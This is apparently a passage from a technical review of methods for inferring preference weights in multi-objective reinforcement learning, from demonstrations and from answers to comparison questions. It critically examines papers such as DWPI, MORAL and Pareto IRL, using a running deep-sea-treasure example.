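Simply combining the experts' data does not work well. Suppose one expert always fetches the nearest treasure and another always fetches the furthest. A learner that copies each half the time averages ten steps and 62.5 units of treasure, which is worse on both counts than fetching 92 units in nine steps. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) address this in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* with an algorithm that separates the experts' data where their actions conflict and pools it elsewhere. They prove that it approaches Pareto-optimal policies faster than any learner that treats each expert separately.

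That method recovers the trade-offs the experts made. Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, try to fill in the trade-offs between them, starting from only two experts who each favour a different objective. Their learner has no access to the objectives' reward signals, so it first infers a reward and a policy from each expert's data. It then trains new rewards under a penalty that keeps each one at a chosen distance from the previous two, close to one and further from the other, and trains a policy on each. Repeating this step fills the gap between the experts with intermediate policies. The distance measure ignores potential shaping, and a small distance limits how much worse a policy can be than the best one for the intended trade-off. Finally, they train a single model on all the policies, with an adjustable input for moving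 between them.

They judged the menus by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible returns a set of policies covers. On simulated cars and robots, their menus scored 16% to 24% higher on average than those of the strongest competing method, which imitated blends of the two datasets. The full system came within about 10% of a method with access to the true rewards. In a driving simulator, they started from a "comfort" driver who never changed lanes and a "sport" driver who often did, and produced intermediate policies that changed lanes once or twice.

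A user of such a menu of policies chooses by looking at behaviour, and a policy's position on the menu does not show how much weight it gives each objective. Kim and colleagues label their policies in order from one expert to the other, so the halfway label does not mean that the two objectives count equally.

### Choosing across every reward that fits

Another group of methods uses the demonstration to rule out some rewards, then looks for a policy that is acceptable under all the rest. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, give an example with two routes. The expert takes the top route, which scores 100 under one set of weights and 70 under another. The bottom route scores 90 under both. If the expert may fall up to 25 points short of the best possible score, both sets of weights remain plausible. Matching the expert leads to the top route, because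 the bottom one scores less than the expert under the first set. Huang and colleagues maximise the worst score, so they choose the bottom route, whose worst score is 90, compared with 70 for the top route. Syed and Schapire instead maximise the worst score relative to the expert.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise this idea and measure the risk that remains. For each possible choice, they compute the largest loss under any reward consistent with the data, and pick the choice where that loss is smallest. They point out that the 2004 and 2007 algorithms already fit this pattern, since both minimise the worst shortfall against the expert over a class of rewards.

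In their illustration, Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and the learner has to estimate how strongly she prefers one driving policy to another. The true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of evidence about Alice leave every answer between −0.62 and 1.02 possible. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence could be wrong by 1.64. The range includes zero, so the evidence does not show which policy Alice prefers. A learner that reports this uncertainty is more useful than one that returns only a single reward.

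Preparing for the worst case can make a learner too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose averaging over the rewards that fit the demonstrations. A policy's score is linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average score is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid. For the expert who fetches 92, averaging the compatible weights evenly gives a treasure weight of 0.155.

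They work with general rewards, where nobody has listed the objectives, and the average reward has a simple form. If the expert is optimal, it is equivalent to giving one point for each action the expert took and none for the alternatives in the same states. Their algorithm gives every action in unvisited states the same intermediate reward. Under one version of the noisy-expert model, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. Averaging over all possible explanations of the expert's behaviour thus rewards the learner for repeating it, which supports the matching view when the learner knows nothing else.

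The result depends on which rewards go into the average. Lazzati and Metelli prove that treating all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely can favour some policies over others before any data arrive. The treasure environment has the same problem. If weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, there is a 50% chance that the expert fetches the treasure worth 124 and a 1.4% chance that the expert fetches the one worth 58. Lazzati and Metelli therefore choose a set of rewards that treats policies equally. They have formulas only for problems small enough to list every state, and tested them on 10-by-10 grids.

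### Where the guarantee stops

Matching the expert's returns is enough only in the environment where the demonstration took place. The expert's return vector depends on the map as well as the expert's preferences, so on a new map it may be impossible to achieve or no longer worth achieving. Abbeel and Ng note that reinforcement learning rests on treating the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their algorithm can do without the true reward only as long as nobody needs to transfer it to a new environment. Huang and colleagues' method can handle a new environment with the same objectives because it keeps the whole set of plausible weights and chooses a policy separately for each map.

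The guarantee also covers only the measured objectives. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward includes an unmeasured part, the loss in performance is proportional to the largest size of that part at any step, which is reassuring when the part is small. But suppose the expert steers around fishing nets on the way to the treasure worth 92. Several routes reach it in nine steps, and all have the return vector (−9, 92). A submarine that goes straight through the nets matches the expert perfectly by the learner's measure, and more demonstrations would not change this, because the learner compares only steps and treasure.

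## The view that demonstrations reveal the weights

The main argument for inferring an expert's weights from demonstrations is that an agent that knows them, such as a submarine, can work out the best trip on any map with the same objectives. Weights are also easier to inspect than behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, object that imitation often produces behaviour that nobody can explain in terms of the principles behind it, whereas weights make a person's priorities explicit. Lu and colleagues also mention using weights to model opponents. In each case the expert only has to do the task, without answering questions or giving numerical weights.

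### Searching for weights that fit

Barrett and Narayanan's *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (2008) provides an early method, though its main aim is to find every policy that is best for some choice of weights. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates an estimate of the highest total reward still available from each state. Barrett and Narayanan's version instead keeps a set of return vectors for each state and drops any vector that is not the best under any weights. Lu and colleagues explain how a learner can use these sets to infer an expert's weights. Whenever the expert chooses one action over another, the best return available after the chosen action must score at least as high, under the expert's weights, as the best return available after the other. The learner keeps only the weights that meet this condition for every choice.

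Suppose the expert's submarine moves five squares to the right along the surface and then four squares down to the treasure worth 92. Each move to the right passes over a nearer treasure, so the expert must prefer one further on. These five moves raise the lower limit on the treasure weight to 0.057, 0.077, 0.091, 0.111 and finally 0.143. The next three moves add no information because the submarine can still reach every remaining treasure by a shortest route. The last move ends the run and gives up the treasure worth 112, which sets an upper limit of 0.167. The learner's two limits then bound exactly the weights compatible with the demonstration.

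This method is exact, but it requires an expert who makes no mistakes. If the expert takes nine steps to reach the treasure worth 78, no weights satisfy all the constraints. The learner also needs the full set of return vectors for every state, which takes a very large amount of computation when there are many states and objectives.

Ikenaga and Arai took a more direct approach in 2018. According to Lu and colleagues, the method trains an agent on some chosen weights, compares its returns with the expert's, and repeats this with other weights until the returns agree. Lu and colleagues call this the projection method because it builds on Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, but they describe its choice of new weights as random sampling. Random sampling would be slow in the treasure environment because each guess means training a new agent. If the guesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner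 needs 42 on average to match an expert who fetches 92 and about 72 to match one who fetches 58.

Takayama and Arai (2022) replaced the random guesses with the multiplicative update from Syed and Schapire's game, which moves weight towards objectives where the learner does worse than the expert. They use the adversary's weights as their estimate of the expert's weights, which is reasonable if the expert is optimal but harder to justify if the expert is suboptimal.

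Both methods must retrain agents for each new expert. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) avoids this by training a single network for all preference weights. The network takes a state and a set of weights as input and predicts a return vector for each action. During training, solutions found under one set of weights can be reused to improve the policy for another. Once trained, the network switches policy when given new weights, so a program can search over weights without further training.

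Lu and colleagues list Yang, Sun and Narasimhan's method among those for inferring preferences, but it does not use demonstrations. The agent faces a new task with hidden weights, receives a single score for each attempt, and looks for the weights whose policy earns the highest score. These scores are much more informative than demonstrations. If a nine-step trip to the treasure worth 92 scores 6.15, then 92w − 9(1 − w) = 6.15, and the treasure weight w is exactly 0.15. Seeing an expert make the same trip narrows the weight only to between 0.143 and 0.167.

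Even with scores, the results were mixed. In one test, the agent walked down a branching tree to reach fruit containing six nutrients, only one of which counted towards the score. After 15 attempts, the program put at least 75% of the weight on the right nutrient in all six versions of the test. In a Super Mario game with five objectives, again with only one counting, the program had 100 attempts at each of five versions and gave the right objective the largest weight in three. In the version that rewarded defeating enemies, it gave enemies a weight of 0.23 and coins a weight of 0.39.

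*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) searches for weights that explain a demonstration using gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error. The search starts from several different sets of weights, including equal ones, because a single search can get stuck at a poor answer. Users can also express their preferences by comparing runs or giving instructions in ordinary language.

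### Training a network to read off the weights

Lu and colleagues' method, Dynamic Weight-based Preference Inference (DWPI), removes the search altogether. They observe that an agent trained for all weights turns weights into behaviour, and that a second network could learn to infer the weights from the behaviour. The agent can produce any number of runs with known weights, so the method needs no training data from people. The method has four steps.

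1. Train an agent that can act on any set of weights. In the treasure environment, this is a separate table of action values for each weight on a grid of hundredths. In larger environments, it is one network with the weights as part of its input.
2. Run the agent under many different weights and record the return vector of each run.
3. Degrade some of the runs, so that the data include imperfect experts.
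4. Train a network to predict the weights from the return vector, by minimising the squared difference between its answer and the true weights.

The second network is small, with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. To infer an expert's weights, the learner averages the returns from the demonstrations and feeds the result through the network, which takes less than a second.

The two versions of the method differ mainly in how they degrade the runs. In the 2023 version, 75% of the training runs were imperfect, but only in wasting time. Lu and colleagues reasoned that people often know where they want to go but not the quickest way there. In the 2024 version, half of the runs were imperfect. To produce them, Lu and colleagues ruled out the worst actions in each state and had the agent choose at random among the rest, with better actions intended to be more likely. This produced second-best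 choices as well as delays.

Lu and colleagues tested DWPI in three environments. Convex Deep Sea Treasure has two objectives. In Traffic, which has five, an agent collects two items and can save time by walking on a road, but doing so breaks the rules and risks a collision with a car. In Item Gathering, which has six, the agent collects green, red and yellow items alongside another agent that seeks only the red ones, and one of the weights is for the other agent's success. They compared DWPI with their own versions of Ikenaga and Arai's projection method and Takayama and Arai's multiplicative method.

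DWPI was faster in every test, even counting the time to train both of its networks. In the 2024 experiments, it was 95% faster than the projection method in the treasure environment, 88% faster in Traffic and 82% faster in Item Gathering. Compared with the multiplicative method, it was 88%, 68% and 50% faster. In the 2023 experiments, it was only about 16% faster than either method in Traffic. But DWPI doesn't need retraining for each new expert, as the other methods do, so the time it saves should grow with the number of experts.

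Training time still depends on the number of objectives. Lu and colleagues calculate that it is proportional to the number of weight vectors in the training set. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 of these vectors for two objectives but about 97 million for six. Anyone using DWPI with six objectives therefore has to train on a much sparser sample, and the network has to interpolate between the sampled weights.

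### Where the answer 0.75 comes from

DWPI did best in the treasure environment. In the 2023 experiment, it inferred a weight in the correct interval for all ten treasures, whether the demonstrations were optimal or included a wasted step or two. The table shows the weights inferred from optimal demonstrations.

| Treasure | Midpoint of the interval (0.01 grid) | DWPI | Projection method | Multiplicative method |
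|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 34 | 0.065 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 58 | 0.085 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 78 | 0.105 | 0.11 | 0.16 (wrong) | 0.10 |
| 86 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 (wrong) | 0.12 |
| 92 | 0.155 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.29 (wrong) |
| 112 | 0.185 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 116 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 122 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 124 | 0.755 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

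All ten of DWPI's estimates are within 0.01 of the midpoint because of how Lu and colleagues trained the network. Many of the training runs have the same return vector, (−19, 124), but their true weights range from 0.51 to 1.00. The network has to output one estimate a for all of them, and its squared error is the sum of (wᵢ − a)² over the true weights wᵢ. That sum is smallest when a is the average of the weights, which for an evenly spaced grid is the midpoint.

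Averaging preserves the behaviour because the compatible weights are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities, and any average of solutions is also a solution. A well-trained network should therefore score 100% here. So would a list of the ten treasures with a midpoint next to each, even if the expert wasted steps, since the amount of treasure still shows where the expert was going. The result confirms that DWPI works as intended, but the test is not demanding. DWPI is more interesting in environments where nobody could write such a list.

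The average is a poor guide to where in the interval the expert's own weight lies. The network gives the same answer, 0.75, for an expert with a treasure weight of 0.95 and for one with a weight of 0.55. The answer also depends on how the designers spread the training weights. If they record treasure in units of ten and again space the weights evenly, the network's answer for the furthest treasure is about 0.95, which is equivalent to 0.68 in the original units. The inferred preference for treasure changes with the designers' choice of unit, even though the expert and the demonstration are the same.

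This does no harm on the original map, but it can on a new one. Suppose the new map has another treasure, worth 125, four steps beyond the last. Going on is worthwhile for anyone with a treasure weight above 0.8. The expert, whose weight is 0.95, would go on, while a submarine using 0.75 would stop at 124 and lose 0.75 in utility, measured with the expert's weights. A method whose main attraction is that weights transfer to new maps should be tested on new maps, but Lu and colleagues tested DWPI only in the environments where they trained it.

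Lu and colleagues offer a proof, based on the universal approximation theorem, that the method is correct. The theorem states that a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. They apply it to a function from return vectors to weights, but such a function exists only if each return vector corresponds to only one set of weights, and the vector (−19, 124) is compatible with half of the possible range. Given this vector, a network can approximate the average of the compatible weights, but no network, however large, can recover the true weight. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it.

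Elsewhere in the same work, they address part of this problem with what they call policy equivalence. Two policies are equivalent if their demonstrations have the same returns, and an inferred weight counts as correct if its policy is equivalent to the expert's. For imperfect demonstrations, they allow a difference in returns too small for one region of weights to be mistaken for another. This is a sensible standard for behaviour, but people who only want to match the expert also use it, and they can meet it without inferring any weights.

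Measured accuracy also depends on how the methods are scored. In 2024 Lu and colleagues scored each method over the whole grid of weights instead of over the ten treasures. Half of the grid leads to the treasure worth 124, so a program that always output 0.75 would score about 50%. A program that identified only the three furthest treasures would score 79%. DWPI again scored 100%, which they reported as 20% above the projection method and 42% above the multiplicative one. Both older methods did well on the two widest intervals but poorly on the narrow ones in the middle.

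### More objectives

With five or six objectives, nobody knows the exact set of compatible weights, so Lu and colleagues measured the error in the weights and in the resulting utility. In Traffic, they used four simulated experts with different attitudes to speed and safety. For the expert who is always fast, the true weights on steps, items, rule-breaking, collisions and hitting walls were 0.12, 0.62, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.01. DWPI estimated them as 0.09, 0.64, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.02. Averaged over the four experts, its squared error was 98% lower than the projection method's.

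Small errors in the weights can still change a trade-off considerably. For the expert who is always safe, the true weights were 0.01 on each step and 0.09 on each step onto the road. These are rounded from original values of 1 and 10, so this expert would walk ten extra steps to avoid one step on the road. DWPI estimated both weights at 0.04, which makes a step on the road no worse than an ordinary extra step. The weight on collisions, which DWPI got right, may still keep the agent off a busy road, but an agent trained on the estimate would have little reason to go around an empty one.

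The largest errors are in the 2023 results for Item Gathering. The table shows four of each expert's six weights alongside DWPI's estimates from optimal demonstrations.

| Expert | True weights: green, red, yellow, other agent's success | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.15, 0.30, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.31, 0.15, 0.30 |
| Cooperative | 0.15, 0.30, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.28, 0.07, 0.28, 0.29 |
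| Fair | 0.25, 0.16, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.27, 0.09, 0.27, 0.28 |
| Generous | 0.27, 0.11, 0.28, 0.26 | 0.28, 0.09, 0.29, 0.26 |

The competitive expert has the same numbers as the cooperative one because a separate marker records that it wants the other agent to fail. DWPI recovers the competitive expert's weights almost exactly, but it gives nearly the same estimate for the other three experts, whose weights are quite different. The cooperative expert values a red item twice as much as a green one, but DWPI estimates that it values a green item four times as much as a red one. The three estimates are also close to one another when the demonstrations are imperfect.

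One explanation is that these three experts behave alike. All of them give weight to collecting items and to the other agent's success, so they may collect similar items despite their different weights. If their returns are nearly equal, training by squared error will produce nearly equal estimates. Lu and colleagues do not report the returns, so the experts may instead behave differently and the network may have failed to distinguish them. The true weights are also unclear, because Lu and colleagues describe the generous expert as giving red items no weight but list its true weight on red as 0.11 in their results.

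Lu and colleagues nevertheless report a large improvement over the older methods, partly because those methods did so badly. For optimal demonstrations, the multiplicative method put at least 98% of the weight on time for all four experts in Item Gathering, and at least 99% in Traffic. Differences in scale between the objectives may be the cause. Syed and Schapire's update rescales the gap between learner and expert so that no objective's weight can change too quickly, but the formula Lu and colleagues print uses the raw gap. Under that formula, with five objectives and 100 rounds, being ten steps slower than the expert would multiply the time weight by 5.2 in one round, while missing one item would multiply the item weight by only 1.18.

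The 2024 experiments suggest that the problem lay in the set-up as well as the method. The multiplicative method captured the general shape of the true weights in Traffic. In Item Gathering, it was about as accurate as the projection method, and DWPI's error was about 75% lower than either method's. Lu and colleagues also kept the minus sign on the competitive expert's weight this time, and report that DWPI recovered it while the projection method did not.

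Reducing a demonstration to its returns causes some of the difficulty, since the expert's route may also be informative. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a version of DWPI on how often the expert visited each square. It was less accurate than the version trained on returns in the treasure environment, more accurate in Traffic and about equal in Item Gathering. They suggest that in a highly random environment, experts with the same weights can get very different rewards, so their movements indicate their weights more reliably.

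All the experts in these experiments were simulated. The same agents produced both the training runs and the test demonstrations, with the same kinds of mistakes. The experiments therefore show that the network can infer preference weights from the behaviour of the agent it learned from. A person may make other mistakes, follow a rule that is not on the list of objectives, or have no fixed weights. Lu and colleagues left demonstrations by real people to future work in both 2023 and 2024.

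### Several experts at once

Recordings from a workplace usually come from many people with different priorities, and newer methods try to use those differences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Experts*, infer the objectives' reward signals rather than assuming they are known. They infer a vector of rewards for each expert and penalize disagreement between the vectors, because they assume that the experts see the same objectives and differ only in how they weigh them. A shared set of rewards lets the learner produce policies for weights that none of the experts had.

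Yang, Zhang and colleagues' system works best when each demonstration is labelled with the expert's weights, and it then approaches the experts' own performance. When a demonstration has no label, a second network predicts the weights from it, much as in DWPI. They report competitive results when labels are scarce or inaccurate. Still, some of the information about weights comes from the labels, and people who label demonstrations have the same trouble choosing numbers as people who state their own weights.

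Comparing experts can also help separate preferences from rules. Suppose a safety rule forbids trips of more than 13 steps, and an expert fetches the treasure worth 112. A learner that doesn't know about the rule infers a treasure weight between 0.167 and 0.2. But the expert stopped there only because of the rule, so the true weight could be anything above 0.167. If other experts with different priorities also never exceed 13 steps, a rule becomes the more likely explanation. Shah and colleagues build on this idea with a method that infers the experts' shared constraints together with each expert's own preferences.

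*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the problem to populations. The method groups agents with similar preferences and learns one set of weights and one policy for each group. All groups share the same set of objectives. The method learns from comparisons between runs rather than from demonstrations alone.

### Drivers and firefighters

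Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply weight inference to human values such as comfort and sustainability, and call a person's weights over such values a value system. Because a value has no natural reward signal, experts first compare pairs of runs on one value at a time and say how much better one run is than the other. A network learns a reward for each value from these comparisons. The learner then infers a particular person's weights from that person's behavior.

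In one example, a driver chooses between two routes. A short trip through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the motorway, because its weighted total is −5.4 and the city route's is −5.6. An observer who assumed that the choice reveals the driver's top priority would wrongly conclude that it was sustainability. The choice implies only that efficiency has less than 0.73 of the total weight, which is consistent with its true share of two-thirds.

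The second stage compares how often the expert and the learner take each action in each state. The learner multiplies each difference in frequency by the reward vector for that action and adjusts its weights using the sum. This sum is the difference between the expert's and the learner's returns, so the weight on a value rises when the learner collects less of it than the expert does. Once the two behave identically, the weights stop changing, even if they differ from the expert's.

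Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks. In the first, which has 1,200 states, firefighters in a burning tower block balance professionalism, which includes waiting for the right equipment, against proximity, which means saving people no matter what. With the true rewards, the learner recovered the weights of all six firefighters to three decimal places. With rewards learned from 10,000 comparisons for each value, its estimates were never off by more than 0.002. These are the most accurate results from any of the methods here. However, the simulated firefighters followed exactly the noisy-expert model that the learner assumed.

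The second task uses part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments. Simulated drivers balance sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and always take the best route for their weights. Apart from ties, the learner reproduced every driver's routes from every starting point. Its estimates of the weights were less accurate. One driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the learner inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, giving about 15% of the total to fuel, which the driver ignored.

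More data would not have corrected this error, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the learner the drivers' complete policies instead of a sample of trips. They attribute it to a correlation between the values. Roads where cars travel faster also tend to use less fuel, so weight can shift between efficiency and sustainability without changing the route. The error had a modest practical effect in their tests. Across random pairs of routes, including bad ones, the inferred weights agreed with this driver's true preferences 95% of the time, compared with about 98% or higher for the other nine drivers.

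Their results also include a driver who weighted all three values equally. On each value, this driver's average return over 1,000 trips was within 0.002 of the average for the driver who ignored fuel. These averages varied by about 0.05 to 0.2 from one sample of trips to another. The learner got close to the equal weights, but it used the complete policies. Someone who had only recorded trips and their returns would have almost no way to tell which of these two drivers cared about fuel.

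## The view that the expert must also be asked

The two Shanghai drivers whose trips look alike might answer differently if asked whether they would take a slower road to save fuel. The driver who ignores fuel would refuse, while the one who weights all three values equally might agree. Their trip records rarely contain this choice. Some researchers therefore treat demonstrations as a first step and have the learner ask the expert about preferences the demonstrations don't reveal.

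In the treasure environment, an expert who fetches the treasure worth 124 could have any treasure weight from 0.5 to 1. Suppose the learner asks the expert whether one more unit of treasure would be worth three more steps. The extra treasure exactly offsets the extra steps at a treasure weight of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, so either answer removes half of the range. The table shows what happens if the learner keeps halving the range and the expert, whose true weight is 0.95, always answers correctly.

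| Would you take this many more steps | for this much more treasure? | Weight tested | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.750 | Yes | 0.750–1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.875 | Yes | 0.875–1 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.938 | Yes | 0.938–1 |
| 31 | 1 | 0.969 | No | 0.938–0.969 |
| 61 | 3 | 0.953 | No | 0.938–0.953 |
| 121 | 7 | 0.945 | Yes | 0.945–0.953 |

Six answers leave a range about 0.008 wide, whereas watching more trips on the same map would not have narrowed it at all. The original trip narrowed the range as much as one answer would, halving it from 0–1 to 0.5–1. A trip to the treasure worth 58 would have narrowed it as much as about six answers, so questions help most when the demonstration reveals little.

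These resemble the decision analysts' trade-off questions, except that the expert only says yes or no and the learner works out the number. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, argue that people find comparing options easier than scoring them, and do it more consistently over time.

### Choosing the next question

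Halving the range is a quick way to learn the weight, but the learner may only need to know which policy to use. Benabbou and Perny (2015), in *Incremental Weight Elicitation for Multiobjective State Space Search*, choose questions for that purpose. Each answer of the form "x is at least as good as y" adds a linear constraint on the weights. Their method then recommends the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the remaining weights, as Lazzati and Metelli's robust method does. That loss is the minimax regret, and the answer to a good question reduces it.

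On the map with an extra treasure, the new one is worth 125 and lies four steps beyond the one worth 124. For weights between 0.5 and 1, the expert could lose up to 1 unit of utility if the learner stops at 124 and up to 1.5 if it goes on, so the minimax regret is 1. If the learner asks whether one more unit of treasure is worth three more steps and the expert says yes, a possible loss of 0.25 remains. If it asks the expert to choose between the two trips, either answer reduces the regret to zero, even though the weight may still be uncertain by 0.2 or 0.3.

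Benabbou and Perny ask their questions while a route-finding program is still searching. The number of Pareto-optimal routes can grow exponentially with the size of the map, so listing them all before asking anything would be slow. The program discards a partial route once no weights consistent with the answers so far could make it part of the best route. New answers only shrink the set of possible weights, so the program never has to bring back a discarded route or restart. *Incremental Elicitation of Criteria Weights in MOCO Problems* applies the same idea to other problems, such as assigning workers to tasks.

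Zintgraf and colleagues start after a planner has produced a set of policies and a user has to pick one. They model the user's utility as a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with an uncertainty estimate at each point, rather than assuming a weighted sum. The model starts from equal weights but drops that assumption after the user's first few answers, because the assumption later hinders the model.

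Zintgraf and colleagues also compare ways of asking. In the usual pairwise method, the user compares two options, and the winner is then compared with a new one. If the first option is the best, the learner never finds out how the others compare. In the ranking method, the user inserts each new option into an ordered list. This gives a complete order from the same number of comparisons. Ranking produced better models of users' preferences than pairwise questions, and in a study with real people, they also liked it most. Zintgraf and colleagues then used the system with the city of Amsterdam in a project on traffic regulation.

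Their system shows users only options from the menu, because impossible ones could bias users, raise false hopes and waste time. That is sensible for picking a policy, but it rules out some questions about weights. Every comparison between two of the ten direct treasure trips tests a weight of 0.5 or less, so none of them would reveal more about an expert who prefers 124. A learner can get around this by offering a deliberately wasteful trip. Choosing between 122 in 17 steps and 124 in 23 steps means deciding whether two more units are worth six more steps, which again tests 0.75. The submarine could make both trips, although the second is worse than a trip already on the menu, which collects 124 in 19 steps.

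### Allowing for wrong answers

One wrong answer ruins the halving method. If the expert in the table had mistakenly said no to the first question, the learner would have discarded every weight above 0.75, including the true one, and no later answer could have restored it. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) therefore replaces the hard limits with a probability distribution over the weights. Each answer makes some weights more likely and others less likely without ruling any out.

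This requires a model of how often people answer wrongly. The usual one is the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same exponential form as the noisy-expert model:

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(V_A − V_B))).

The model predicts nearly random answers when two options have similar utility and almost always the right answer when the difference is large. An expert with a treasure weight of 0.95 gains 0.8 in utility by taking three more steps for one more unit of treasure, so the model predicts a yes 69% of the time. An expert with a weight of 0.55 would lose 0.8 from the same trade, but the model still predicts a yes 31% of the time. If all weights from 0.5 to 1 were initially equally likely, a yes would raise the probability that the weight is above 0.75 from 50% to only 62%.

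Asking about larger amounts makes the answer more informative. Asking whether the expert would accept 30 steps for ten units tests the same weight, but a yes raises the probability to 93%. However, this results from the formula, which assumes that people answer more reliably when the numbers are larger. If the designers recorded both objectives in units ten times smaller, the numbers would be ten times larger and every answer would look more trustworthy, although the expert would be no more careful.

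### Learning objectives from demonstrations and weights from answers

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations with answers to questions in a setting where some objectives have no reward signal. It first uses IRL to infer a separate reward function from the demonstrations of each of several experts. Designers can add their own reward for the main task. One person then answers questions that determine how to combine these rewards.

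The second stage starts by treating all non-negative weight vectors up to a fixed length as equally likely. The system trains an agent on the average of the plausible weights, shows the person two of the agent's recent runs to compare, updates the distribution with the logistic model, and repeats. This produces one trained policy without training a separate one for each possible set of weights.

For each pair of runs, the system calculates how much of the distribution each of the two possible answers would be expected to remove. It then picks the pair for which the smaller of these amounts is largest. With exact answers, this halves the range. The rule has a flaw when answers are noisy. Two identical runs also get the highest possible score, because the model predicts a 50–50 answer, even though that answer would reveal nothing. In practice, the rule still worked better than choosing pairs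 at random.

Peschl and colleagues warn that scale also matters here, because if a learned reward takes large values, a single answer can rule out much of the distribution over weights. They therefore divide each learned reward by the return of an agent trained to imitate the expert it was learned from. The resulting weights describe how closely to follow each demonstrator, not how many cleaned tiles are worth one person helped.

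The system was tested on two simulated tasks. In Emergency, an agent has 75 steps on a small grid to escort six lost people and use a fire extinguisher. The designers' reward covers only the time spent at the extinguisher, and the system learned from 50 demonstrations to value rescuing people. A program then answered 25 questions, always preferring the run that saved more people and using time at the extinguisher to break ties.

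| Method | Questions | People saved, out of 6 | Time at the extinguisher | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 | 6 million |
| One reward learned from comparisons alone | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 | 12 million |

Ten questions were enough for the agent to save everyone consistently, though it spent less time at the extinguisher than after 25. The comparison with the other method is uneven, because that method had neither the demonstrations nor the designers' reward, and its extra questions were meant to make up for this. The comparison still shows how many answers those two sources can replace.

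The second task, Delivery, has 12 packages to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and eight vases to avoid, and the agent has only 50 steps. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both tried not to break vases. A program answered the agent's questions according to a target ratio of deliveries, people helped and tiles cleaned, such as 3:1:1. Peschl and colleagues tried every ratio of the numbers one to three, and after 25 questions most agents came close to the target. The experiment shows that answers can steer behaviour, but it doesn't measure whether the system recovered anyone's weights, because a target ratio is not a set of weights.

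In another test, the program always chose the run that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer as training went on, because both learned rewards discouraged breaking vases and no combination of them with non-negative weights could reverse that. This protects the system against a malicious person answering the questions. It also means honest answers could not remove a bad habit that all the demonstrators share.

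Peschl and colleagues also tested how much the choice of questions matters. With well-chosen questions, agents came closer to the desired ratio as the number of questions grew. With random questions, agents did worse after 50 questions than after 25. Replacing 10% of the answers with random ones sharply reduced accuracy, and further noise did less damage. Even with 30% random answers, well-chosen questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers.

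### How many answers are enough

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, address this mathematically. If answers follow the logistic model, the number of comparisons needed to estimate the weights on d objectives to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is on the order of

d log(1/δ) / ε².

They also give a lower bound of order d/ε², so no method can do much better in general. The steps of their printed proof lead to ε⁴ in the denominator rather than ε², because the error in the weights is the square root of the error they bound first. But ε² is the usual rate for logistic regression, so the theorem is probably right.

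By the formula, halving the error takes four times as many questions when the answers are noisy, whereas one more question is enough when they are exact. Suppose an expert's treasure weight is close to 0.75 and the learner keeps asking about three steps for one unit of treasure. The standard error is then 0.05 after 100 noisy answers and 0.025 after 400.

The theorem also requires that the compared returns, taken together, differ in every direction. If no pair of runs in Lu and colleagues' Traffic environment differed in collisions, no number of answers would reveal the weight on collisions. Pairs taken from ordinary driving records in Shanghai would have a milder version of this problem, because speed and fuel use vary together. Cherukuri and Lala recognise that people often compare similar runs in practice and suggest choosing questions actively.

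They tested their method on a simulated thermostat that balances energy against comfort. The true weights were 0.3 for energy and 0.7 for comfort, and the estimates averaged 0.232 and 0.768. These estimates overstate the value of a unit of comfort relative to a unit of energy by 42%, though they describe the result as high fidelity. Their method estimates a range of weight directions, but it was barely more accurate than plain logistic regression. The total error across the two weights was 0.136 for their method, 0.139 for logistic regression and 0.354 for weights drawn at random.

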